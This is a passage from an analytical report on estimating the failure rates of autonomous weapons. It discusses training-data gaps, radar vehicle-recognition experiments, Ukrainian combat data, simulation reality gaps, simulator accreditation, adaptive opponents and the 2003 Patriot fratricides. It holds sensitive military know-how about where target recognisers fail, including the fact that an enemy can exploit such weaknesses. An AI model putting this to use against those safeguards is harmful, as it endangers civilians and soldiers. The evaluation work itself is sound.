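Labels are another weak point. The Department of Defense notes that labelling military data takes specialist knowledge, and that manual labelling is slow and often inadequate. A specialist who sees a warm shape under a net may have to guess whether it is a howitzer or a generator, and after a strike there may be nothing left to check. Wrong labels also distort test results. If labellers get 2% of the test images wrong, a perfect recogniser will appear to fail 2% of the time, while one that has learned the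 labellers' mistakes will look better than it is.

Even a large collection of data may contain few examples of rare events. If one encounter in 5,000 involves soldiers trying to surrender beside their vehicle, 10,000 recorded encounters will contain about two examples, too few to learn from and far too few to measure a failure rate. Developers can add artificial images, but these introduce their own errors.

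Armed forces restrict access to combat recordings, and the Department of Defense expects some manufacturers to call their data proprietary and refuse to share them with government evaluators. An evaluator who cannot inspect the training data cannot tell which situations are missing and has to guess where to test.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the usual measure of technological maturity overlooks these problems. The Pentagon rates new technologies on a nine-point scale, and a prototype can reach level 7 by working in an operational environment. It may still fail on inputs unlike its training data, as when a vision system trained mostly on desert scenes is used in a jungle. Browne and Bailey, of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, would add a check on whether the data are large, varied and accurate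 enough for the intended mission. This would catch obvious gaps, such as the lack of jungle scenes, but evaluators would still need some idea of the operational profile to judge how much variety is enough.

### Radar images of vehicles

Radar research has an unusually long public record of how recognition programs perform outside the conditions they were trained in. A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into an image, by day or night and in any weather. In the 1990s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released a set of such images called MSTAR, which shows ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, a program trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then has to recognise the same types of vehicle in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern programs get about 99% right.

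In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much a network's recognition score depends on the vehicles themselves. A modern network scored 99.1% on the full images. Shaya then blacked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This result is close to the hypothetical case of a robot that learns to detect churned mud instead of tanks. Researchers had warned since 2004 that the training and test images shared the same background clutter.

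MSTAR also offers few ways to test how a program performs when conditions change. Most of its public images come from a single location, and many vehicle types are missing at the steeper angles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, includes tests in which a program is trained on images taken at 17 degrees and tested on images taken at up to 45 degrees, but these tests cover only three or four types of vehicle.

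*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection built at China's National University of Defense Technology. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle at four look-down angles and in five kinds of scene, including a city, a factory and woodland. The researchers tried ten recognition programs on it, changing one condition at a time between training and testing.

| What changed between training and testing | Best accuracy among the ten programs |
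|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Angle at which the radar looked down | 43.1% |
| Kind of scene | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

The programs had fewer training images when conditions changed, but this explains little of the difference between the rows. The polarisation and look-down angle tests each provided 24,361 training images, yet the best scores were 84.6% and 43.1% respectively. A vehicle's echo depends heavily on the angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists other influences that an army can't control in an enemy's vehicles, including their configuration, material and camouflage.

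Shaya ran the blackout test on this collection too and found that the background helped the network in familiar scenes but misled it in new ones. After training on sandstone and bare soil, the network got 96.8% right on fresh images of those scenes and 22.8% in the city, the factory and the woodland. When Shaya removed the background from all the images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. A larger model relied on the background even more, although it had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images.

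In another experiment, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles they came from. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though it might help with a larger collection.

The result that should worry weapon designers most is that filling most of the gaps in the training data made the network worse at recognising the vehicles for which gaps remained. Shaya trained the network on 30 types of vehicle at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on another ten types only at 15 degrees. Tested on those ten types at 60 degrees, it recognised 9.0% of the images and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. When trained without any 60-degree images, it had recognised 22.4%. The network had apparently learned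 to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a clue to which vehicles could be in it.

An army's collection may well have such gaps, with many images of its own vehicles from every angle but only a few of the enemy's. A user would see the network do fairly well, getting 68.6% correct, on the vehicles it had been trained on at 60 degrees, and might not suspect a problem with the others.

These percentages are not weapon failure rates. The programs had to choose among as many as 40 types and could not answer "none of these". Confusing two models of van also does no harm if the robot attacks neither. But the experiments show that an excellent score in familiar conditions can fail to predict a terrible score in others.

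Even the larger collection leaves out some hard cases. Liu and colleagues flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. They kept the vehicles apart from one another and could not label some that were too well hidden. Even with these simplifications, and with vehicles they could park wherever they liked, eight people took six months to gather the images, and another sixteen took about four months to label and check them.

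### Putting the profile into the estimate

Dong, Huang and colleagues turned the weighted average into a working method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Most of them were at the University of Liverpool, and two were at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

The method divides all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. It estimates each cell's share of use from how densely the recorded data cluster around it. It estimates a cell's failure rate by running the program on many slightly different inputs from the cell and counting the wrong answers. Multiplying the two numbers for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability that the program misclassifies the next input.

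In their simplest example, Dong and colleagues tested a program that sorts points on a square into classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The program's failure rate was 0.30% when they counted every cell equally, and 0.49% when they weighted each cell by the share of points expected to fall in it. The weighted rate was higher because the program made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the points were also most crowded. Photographs have far too many possible cells for this method, so the researchers compressed each image into a handful of features, estimated the shares from those, and checked only a sample of cells.

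The method assumes that each class makes up the same share of the recorded data as it does of the objects the weapon encounters in use. Dong and colleagues concede that this may be false in practice, because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every class so that the program does well on all of them. A data set with similar numbers of tanks and tractors is useful for training, but it can't show how many tractors there are per tank on the battlefield.

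Cells without any data are a harder problem. They have no recorded right answer, so the method treats the program's most frequent answer as correct. If the program consistently mistakes tractors for tanks in such a cell, the method counts the cell as almost free of failures. In an example with dense data, the method estimated a failure rate of 0.52%, compared with an error of 0.79% in an ordinary test. With sparse data, it estimated 0.83%, compared with 8.0% in the ordinary test. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to robust programs, whose answers rarely change when an input changes slightly. That may be right, but the gap was widest where the data were sparsest, which one would also expect if the method were counting the program's consistent errors as correct answers.

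They also applied the method to a physical ground vehicle and to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects offshore equipment. The underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The team gathered training images in a large simulated pool and ran missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to an accident. In one branch, the vehicle misclassified an object and then came too close to the equipment it was inspecting. Engineers can use such a tree to work back from an acceptable accident rate to the misclassification rate they can allow.

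It is easy to count how often the vehicle meets each object in a test tank with six objects, but an army would need the same count for ambulances, tractors and enemy vehicles in a town it has not yet entered.

### Combat data from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given developers many more real recordings than earlier developers had. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI, holds more than 5 million labelled frames. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

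In August 2026, Ukraine agreed to make Britain the first foreign country with access to its combat data. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on the data, but only inside a protected system, and they can't download the frames. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

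*Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

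These recordings greatly reduce the shortage of data on enemy vehicles, at least for Russian ones. They show equipment as it looks in war, dirty, damaged and under nets, through cameras that soldiers use. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry credits systems trained on the data with analysing more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and helping to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

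The 70% detection rate is impressive if it is right, but it doesn't measure the reliability of an autonomous weapon, because the software helps people find targets and a person may catch its mistakes. The true rate could be lower, since targets that neither the software nor anyone else noticed are hard to count. It also leaves out false alarms.

Some gaps come from how armies collect the data. A drone grounded by fog records nothing, and one that loses its video link may deliver nothing after that point. The data is therefore likely to contain few examples of the conditions that cause a weapon the most trouble. Labellers can mark only the vehicles they can see, so the best-hidden ones will be missing from the labels or, worse, treated as empty ground. Most drone cameras also look down, while the search robot sees a vehicle from the side, at about wheel height. The radar results are a reason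 to test the effect of that change of angle before trusting the training.

Ukrainian officials name only military categories. Their list isn't complete, and the frames surely include some civilian vehicles in the background. But estimating wrongful engagements requires knowing how many ambulances, buses and tractors the labellers marked as such, and in what surroundings.

The quantity of data can also mislead. Half a million hours is 57 years of video, but a drone may circle over the same tree line for much of a flight, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If developers split these frames at random into training and test data, the test will contain near-copies of the training images, and the recogniser's score will be too high. They can avoid this by assigning whole flights, places or months to either training or testing.

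All the recordings come from the war in Ukraine. Another army may fight a different enemy in a jungle or a large city. Even in Ukraine, conditions keep changing as both sides adapt, so delayed data are partly out of date when developers receive them.

The locked platform could still be valuable for testing. If Ukraine set aside some recent frames that no developer had seen, a buyer could compare every company's recogniser on the same material, with results broken down by weather, distance and type of vehicle. The buyer would then have measured failure rates for many real situations, but would have to estimate how often each situation would occur in its own war.

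## What simulation adds and the errors it introduces

Simulation can produce encounters that no army has recorded. Testers can send the search robot into a town it has never entered, fill a street with smoke, and then rerun the encounter with an ambulance in place of the tank. If each encounter takes a minute to run, a thousand computers can run a million in about 17 hours, while a million live trials at 20 a day would take 137 years.

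The drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-driving cars, describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. Other errors create false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that the real machine doesn't have. With a weapon, false confidence is more dangerous than false alarms. The Department of Defense advises testers to use simulation alongside live trials, not in place of them.

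### One simulated encounter

Suppose the robot enters a street where a lorry is burning. An ambulance stands behind the smoke, and a few people are walking away from it. The simulator has to compute what the robot's camera would record, what the robot would do and whether that action would be right.

A simulation of the terrain and the weather needs the shapes of the buildings, the materials of the surfaces, and measurements of how smoke spreads and how much light it blocks. The shapes are the easiest of these to obtain. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven from aerial images and a public database of Dutch buildings. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the Dutch defence ministry paid for part of the study. Their simulated junction had fewer bicycles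 and people than the real one. A simulated town would probably also have too few objects, which would give the robot fewer chances to mistake something for a target than it would have in a real town.

Next, the simulator turns the scene into the image the robot's camera would produce. This requires measurements of the actual camera's blur, noise and response to a bright flame in a dark street. Simulating a thermal camera also requires the temperatures of engines, walls and bodies. The TNO team blurred moving cars, added a glow around lights at night and made wet ground reflective. They then ran the same recognition program on real and simulated images of the junction. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and missed vehicles and false alarms lower them.

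| Conditions | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The scores on real and simulated images almost agree for rainy nights, but they fell for different reasons. Darkness lowered the real-image score only a little and rain at night lowered it a lot, while darkness caused nearly all of the drop in the simulated score and rain caused none. A tester who checked only rainy nights would have called the simulator accurate. The real-image scores are also rough, because each comes from 60 frames of a single video.

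A simulation also has to model how the people and vehicles in the street behave, and good measurements of behaviour are harder to get. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 50 deal with the realism of surrounding traffic and only 12 with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Recordings show what people did when no robot was there, so developers have to assume how people would react to one driving towards them. If simulated civilians always step aside, the tests won't show how the robot responds to the man who runs back to the ambulance across its line of fire.

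The weapon's own software can be the most realistic part of the simulation, because testers can run the same program that the weapon will carry. The Department of Defense recommends this where practical, but warns that a manufacturer may withhold the software unless the contract requires access. Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so it may behave slightly differently when testers speed up the simulation.

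The simulation still needs a model of the robot's body, built from measurements of how the robot accelerates, turns and stops. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared a small self-driving model car with its simulated copy. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car turned in a radius of about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real one needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. A simulated search robot with a similar error would come round a corner at a different angle from the real robot and see a different picture.

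A simulator has the exact position of every object it places, but someone still has to decide which objects count in the scoring. Fokkinga and colleagues also used footage of drives around Karlsruhe, for which other researchers had made a frame-by-frame virtual copy. On a crowded city street, human labellers had marked 2,898 vehicles in the real footage, while the simulator marked 5,327 in the copy. The recognition program missed 345 vehicles in the real footage and 1,681 in the copy, but it had 3,028 false alarms in the real footage and only 913 in the copy. Some of the false alarms in the real footage were cars that the labellers had left out because other objects partly hid them. Many of the vehicles missed in the copy were cars that a person could hardly see either. Unless testers apply the same labelling rule to both, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the images and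 how much from the scoring.

### Why more runs do not help

Suppose testers run a million simulated encounters and the robot attacks the wrong target in 100 of them. The estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. Ten million runs at the same rate would narrow the interval to between 0.94 and 1.06 in 10,000. These intervals measure uncertainty about the robot's failure rate in the simulator and don't account for how much that rate may differ from its failure rate in war.

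Statisticians can express that difference as a total variation distance. Take any event, such as "the robot fires at an ambulance", and compare its probability in the simulation with its probability in reality. The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference that any event can show:

d = maximum over all events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|.

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if the simulation and reality have nothing in common. At a distance of 0.01, no event is more than one percentage point likelier in one than in the other, which sounds like an excellent simulator. But a wrongful engagement is one of those events, so all that testers can guarantee is

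p(real) ≤ p(sim) + d = 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101.

The real rate could be about 1%, a hundred times the simulated one. This would happen if 99 in 100 real encounters went as simulated, but in the other one low sun on the smoke produced a glare that nobody had modelled and the robot always fired. More simulator runs would not reveal the error, because none of them would include the glare.

The 1% is a worst case, since most modelling errors probably do less harm and some make the robot look worse than it is. Still, to guarantee a real rate of at most 1 in 1,000, testers would have to show that the distance was no more than 0.0009. To be 95% confident that even one unmodelled effect, such as the glare, occurs in less than 0.09% of encounters, they would have to examine about 3,330 real encounters without finding it. They could show the 1 in 1,000 limit directly with 2,995 clean live trials and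 no simulator.

Camera images pose a further difficulty because a program can often tell a rendered picture from a photograph. If it always can, the distance is 1 and the bound excludes nothing. Testers therefore have to argue that most of the visible differences don't affect what the robot does, which is hard to do for a learned component.

The reality gap is a form of representativeness error, and repeating simulations doesn't remove it, as Lambertenghi and colleagues also note. This error is easy to overlook in simulation because the sampling error shrinks so fast.

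### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

A developer who lacks pictures of enemy vehicles can generate synthetic ones with a simulator. The simulator can produce any number of images, label every object in them, and fill known gaps such as a missing viewing angle. Problems arise when the same simulator also produces the test data.

Suppose every simulated tank comes from one digital model with tracks that are too shiny. The robot learns to look for shiny tracks. The test images show new streets, light and distances, but the same tracks, so the robot finds nearly every tank. In the field, the tracks are caked with mud and the robot finds few tanks. Testers could generate another million test images without noticing the problem, because the training and test images all use the same tank model and contain the same false clue.

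*Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with military targets. The researchers, from the South Korean institute KAIST and the defence company LIG Nex1, used a video-game engine to make 5,996 images of tanks, soldiers, artillery, drones, helicopters and other vehicles. A detector trained and tested on synthetic images scored 99.2%. A detector trained on the synthetic images but tested on real photographs from the web scored 5.8%, or 15.3% under a more lenient rule about how precisely it had to outline each object.

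Jeong and colleagues don't state whether the 99.2% and the 5.8% come from the same detector and scoring rule, so the exact drop is uncertain. They also discarded synthetic images whose objects were tiny or unrecognisable, which made the synthetic test easier. But the photographs weren't impossibly hard, since the same type of detector scored 46.2% on them after training on 600 real photographs, and 80.4% under the lenient rule. For tanks alone, it scored 2.9% after training on synthetic images and 51.1% after training on real photographs.

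Synthetic images can still be useful for training. A detector trained first on the synthetic images and then on the 600 photographs scored 51.5%, somewhat better than one trained on the photographs alone, although their lenient scores were about equal.

An army with 774 real photographs, the number in this study, will therefore want to train on as many as it can and test in simulation. This is the most direct way the demand for training data weakens an assessment. Holding some photographs back for testing is better, even if the robot ends up slightly worse. Jeong and colleagues kept 174 for testing, which were enough to reveal the flaws of a detector that might have passed the synthetic test.

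A second simulator also helps if it is separate from the first. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators, which guard against the developer's mistakes and wishful thinking. But two teams can buy the same digital tank, rely on the same smoke measurements and build on the same game engine. Both simulators would then show the robot the same shiny tracks. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with physical results, and ask toolmakers to document what their simulators share.

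### How simulated tests compare with real ones

The model-car study is unusually informative because Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco changed one part of the test at a time. They tested two driving programs, each of which had to keep the car on an indoor track and avoid obstacles. One program located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering. The researchers ran both in a full simulation, in a fully real test, and in two mixtures. In one mixture, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, it used its real sensors, with virtual objects added to their data.

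The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track. The first two rows are for the harder of two obstacle layouts in the first room.

| Driving program | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
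| Camera network, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On a track in one room, the same simulator greatly overestimated the performance of one program and greatly underestimated that of the other, a camera network. In another room, it overestimated the camera network's performance. A tester who had measured the simulator's error for the camera network in the first room and applied that correction in the second would have made the estimate worse.

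The camera network was trained on real images of the first room, which may be why it failed on rendered ones. In the second room, the real background was new to it, and the simulation apparently didn't reproduce what made that background difficult. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor program's planner the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in eight runs, simulated or real. They concluded that the real failures had come from perception, and that the simulated sensor's readings were too clean to cause them.

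There were few runs, so the exact match between the last two columns is partly luck. But the car's paths also matched reality best when it used its real sensors, so the failure counts aren't the only evidence for the result.

The simulation errors look milder on the Karlsruhe footage. The larger of the two recognition programs that Fokkinga and colleagues tested scored 0.86 on a real forest road and 0.88 on its virtual copy, and 0.50 on both versions of a street with a busy junction. On the crowded city street it scored 0.75 in reality and 0.63 in the copy. The easiest and hardest drives were the same in simulation as in reality, but the simulated scores put the three in between in the wrong order. That may be good enough for deciding where to run live trials, but estimating a failure rate requires accurate scores.

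Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94% report some validation or measurement of the gap between simulation and reality, but the checks are mostly narrow. The survey sorts the measures into four families: what the sensors see, how the car drives, how it moves physically, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measures from more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four.

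Simulated images can become more realistic without any change in how the car drives, while a tiny timing error can determine whether it brakes soon enough. To trust a simulated failure rate, a tester therefore needs evidence linking the sensor data to the car's behaviour and that behaviour to the pass or fail result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the studies provide this evidence, and a study that covers several families doesn't necessarily connect them. The survey also leaves out unpublished industrial work, which may include some of the best checking.

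### From roads to battlefields

Simulations of weapons are open to the same errors. A search robot also has sensors that are messier than their models, and a learned component that may react unexpectedly to a rendered image. Its simulator could also make the task too easy in one town and too hard in the next. Separate errors can cancel out in its test results, as they did on the rainy night in Eindhoven.

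A gap of 0.02 or 0.20 for cars at a Dutch junction is a poor guide to the size of the error for howitzers under nets seen through a thermal camera. Battlefields also contain things that road simulators rarely have to model, such as explosions, burning fuel and buildings that change shape during the test.

The biggest difference is access to the conditions being simulated. A car company that doubts its simulation of a junction can send a car there the next day and compare. It can also record the behavior of thousands of drivers, most of whom follow the same traffic rules and try not to crash. An army can't collect data from a future battlefield. It may never have had its sensors near the enemy's newest vehicle, and enemy soldiers will be trying to make the weapon fail.

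Mixed testing, the most faithful substitute in the model-car study, would only partly help an army. A robot on a range could use its real cameras while a computer inserted enemy tanks into the images. The ground, light and camera noise would be real, but the tanks, which the army has the fewest pictures of, would still be simulated. The method looks more useful for estimating the rate of wrongful engagements, since an army can park real tractors and ambulances on the range and needs virtual objects only for the rest of the scene.

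### Accreditation

The Pentagon has a formal procedure for deciding whether testers may rely on a simulation. Testers verify the simulator against its specification, as they do a weapon, but they validate it by comparing it with reality. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulator for a stated purpose.

A Department of Defense manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the rules for simulation in operational and live-fire tests. It took effect in December 2024, and the Pentagon's developmental and operational test offices followed it with a joint handbook, the *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025).

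The operational office is called DOT&E, after its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Its test-planning guidance ties a simulation's accreditation to a specific intended use. If a simulation is accredited only for predicting how far away the robot detects tanks in clear weather, testers cannot use it as evidence about ambulances in smoke. The operational test agency, which runs the test, must assess the simulation itself, and DOT&E must agree to the plan beforehand.

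The guidance also recommends that testers focus on whether the complete simulated system and its environment match reality, in addition to checking the parts. This is sensible because parts that are accurate individually can produce an inaccurate simulation when combined. But the rainy night in Eindhoven is a reason to keep checking the parts too, since the complete simulation matched reality that night even though its parts did not.

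Accreditation makes someone responsible for the decision and puts the simulator's known limits on record. It doesn't produce a number like the total variation distance, and it can't supply missing measurements. *DOT&E's Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation (2016)*, a memo that the 2024 manual replaced, named systems designed for heavily defended areas as a case where simulation would be important. Testers also have the least chance of checking a simulator against reality in those areas.

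Fokkinga and colleagues needed labelled real images to show that a score on simulated images can stand in for a score on real ones, but the simulation was supposed to make those labelled images unnecessary. They looked for a check that would work without labels, such as comparing how the program's confidence changed with a vehicle's distance from the camera in real and simulated images. They found differences almost everywhere, even for the Karlsruhe street where the real and simulated scores were both 0.50, so these checks were of little use for telling good simulations from bad ones. The team concluded that nobody had yet found a way to validate such a simulation without real data.

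An army can base parts of a simulation on real measurements of smoke on a range, the camera in a laboratory and the heat of a tractor in a field, and use them in any number of simulated encounters. Testers can also use a simulator to search for failures and then try to reproduce them live, which requires much less trust in the simulator's failure rates. But they can't check the full combination of smoke, fire, damaged buildings and enemy vehicles, which is the reason for simulating.

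Even where live trials are possible, a few hundred of them are weak evidence that a very low simulated failure rate is correct. A robot that fails on average once in 200 encounters still has a 22% chance of passing 299 trials in a row, and that record would seem to confirm a simulator that had predicted one failure in 10,000.

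## Opponents who adapt and conditions that change

Suppose the live trials and the simulator agree, and both are right: the search robot is 99% reliable in the conditions its army expects. An enemy who keeps losing vehicles to it will look for situations in which it fails and then produce more of them. If a new countermeasure appears in a fifth of encounters, and the robot fails in half of those, its reliability becomes

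0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892,

or about 89%. Nothing in the robot has changed, but it now fails almost eleven times as often. If the enemy extends the countermeasure to three-fifths of encounters, reliability falls to about 70%.

The testers' 99% was correct for the conditions they measured, and more trials in those conditions would have confirmed it. But reliability in war also depends on the enemy, so it has no fixed value that longer testing could establish.

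### Average and worst case

A failure rate averaged over situations works well for weather, because fog doesn't become more common when a robot handles it badly. An opponent's behaviour does depend on what the robot handles badly. If the opponent controls a share a of encounters, and always picks the situation in which the robot does worst, then

p(use) = (1 − a) × p(average) + a × p(worst).

When a is 0, this is the ordinary average. As a approaches 1, it approaches the maximum, which is the failure rate in the worst situation the opponent can create.

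An army needs the average to estimate how many missiles to order, or how many vehicles a robot will find in a month of routine patrols. The maximum is more useful when the enemy picks the time and place, as when an air defence has to stop one determined raid. It is also more useful for wrongful engagements that an enemy might provoke on purpose, since the enemy can repeat a trick that has worked once.

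The maximum failure rate over every imaginable condition is useless, because every camera fails in thick enough smoke. Testers have to restrict it to conditions that a particular opponent can create, and then estimate how often that opponent can create them without hindering its own forces too much. They can't learn either from trials of the robot. Smoke also blinds the side that uses it, and a tank hidden under a net all day isn't attacking, so a weapon that forces an opponent to take these measures can be useful even while its hit rate falls.

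The choice of reliability measure can change which weapon an army should buy. In a hypothetical comparison, Robot A is 99% reliable in normal conditions and 50% reliable against a countermeasure, while Robot B is 95% reliable in normal conditions and 90% reliable against the same countermeasure.

| Share of encounters with the countermeasure | Reliability of Robot A | Reliability of Robot B |
|---|---|---|
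| None | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | 94% |
| 60% | 70% | 92% |
| All | 50% | 90% |

Trials without the countermeasure would favour Robot A, but Robot B is better once the countermeasure appears in more than about 9% of encounters.

The same arithmetic affects what engineers should fix. If Robot A faces the countermeasure 20% of the time, raising its normal reliability from 99% to 99.9% improves its overall reliability by less than one percentage point. Halving its failures against the countermeasure improves overall reliability by five points, at least until the enemy finds another weakness.

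A rare weakness also matters more when an enemy can exploit it. If the robot always fails in a situation that arises by chance in 1 in 1,000 encounters, the weakness adds only 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. If an enemy learns of the weakness and can recreate the situation in one encounter out of five, the weakness adds about 20 points.

Most opponents want the robot to miss targets, but their countermeasures can also increase wrongful engagements. If enemy vehicles become harder to recognise, the army may let the robot fire with less certainty to find them again. The robot will then attack more tractors and ambulances, even though the enemy has not made those look like tanks.

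### New missions and new places

Conditions can also change without anyone trying to defeat the weapon. The Department of Defense uses the term "mission evolution" for changes in what commanders need a system to do, and gives two examples. An autonomous aircraft built for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict might have to do the same job in a major war where satellite navigation doesn't work. A ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain, or where there are no markings.

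An enemy may well have caused a loss of satellite navigation, but some changes in conditions involve no opponent, such as moving a vehicle to Britain, where traffic keeps left. After a move like that, testers can still use an average if they recalculate it for the new place.

The Department of Defense warns that commanders may use an autonomous system in a new situation that it can't handle, or hold it back from one that it could. Both mistakes are more likely when nobody has clearly defined the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is approved for use.

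### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that uses computers to track and classify objects in the air and missiles to shoot them down. The US Army originally meant it to destroy aircraft but has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the 1991 Gulf War (Hawley, 2007). Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* is a review for the Army Research Laboratory of how well the system's designers had allowed for its human operators.

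Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Patriot performed very well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But American units made only 11 engagements in total, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

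The same two shootdowns were a much smaller share of the 41,000 coalition flights, about 1 in 20,000. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a tiny rate of wrongful engagements meant that a large share of attacks were wrongful, as with the robot in the town. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 20,000 flights, testers would have needed about 60,000 representative flights without a shootdown, which is more than coalition aircraft made in the entire war.

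The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software "seemed to be a poor match to the conditions" of the war in Iraq. The system ran largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust it. That made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced only a few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The British inquiry described the same mismatch in more detail. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The crew had also trained on generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi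 ones or to false alarms.

Several safeguards then failed. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's coded signal, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley.

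Some of these problems had already appeared in training and testing. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley found that Patriot had also misclassified objects in the air during operational tests. The army assumed that crews would compensate but never tested that assumption, and crews that have learned to trust the computer are poor at catching its mistakes.

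Neither the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board blamed an Iraqi countermeasure. New surroundings and known faults were enough.

### Weapons that keep learning

The weapon can also change after testing. Some machine-learning systems continue to adjust themselves in use, which the Department of Defense calls dynamic learning. The department says the practice is not yet widespread and warns that test results for such a system are only a "snapshot" of its performance.

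In the department's example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle had to cross a ploughed field. Its performance could also drift away from what its users need, or it could lose nearly all of its original training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The ability to handle rare situations is especially vulnerable because the system seldom meets them in everyday use, so a robot that spends months among lorries and tractors might get worse at recognising a surrender.

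Each adjustment a robot makes as it learns calls for new trials, just as a software update does, but nobody has chosen or reviewed the adjustment. A robot that learned every night would need new trials every day. Copies of a robot that learn separately also grow different from one another, so trials of one gradually become weaker evidence about the others.

An opponent can influence what a weapon that learns experiences, and therefore what it learns. But the Department of Defense points out that a system that can't adapt has the disadvantage of responding predictably to enemy actions, and that a trustworthy learning system could have significant advantages when conditions change fast.

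### Attack drones in Ukraine

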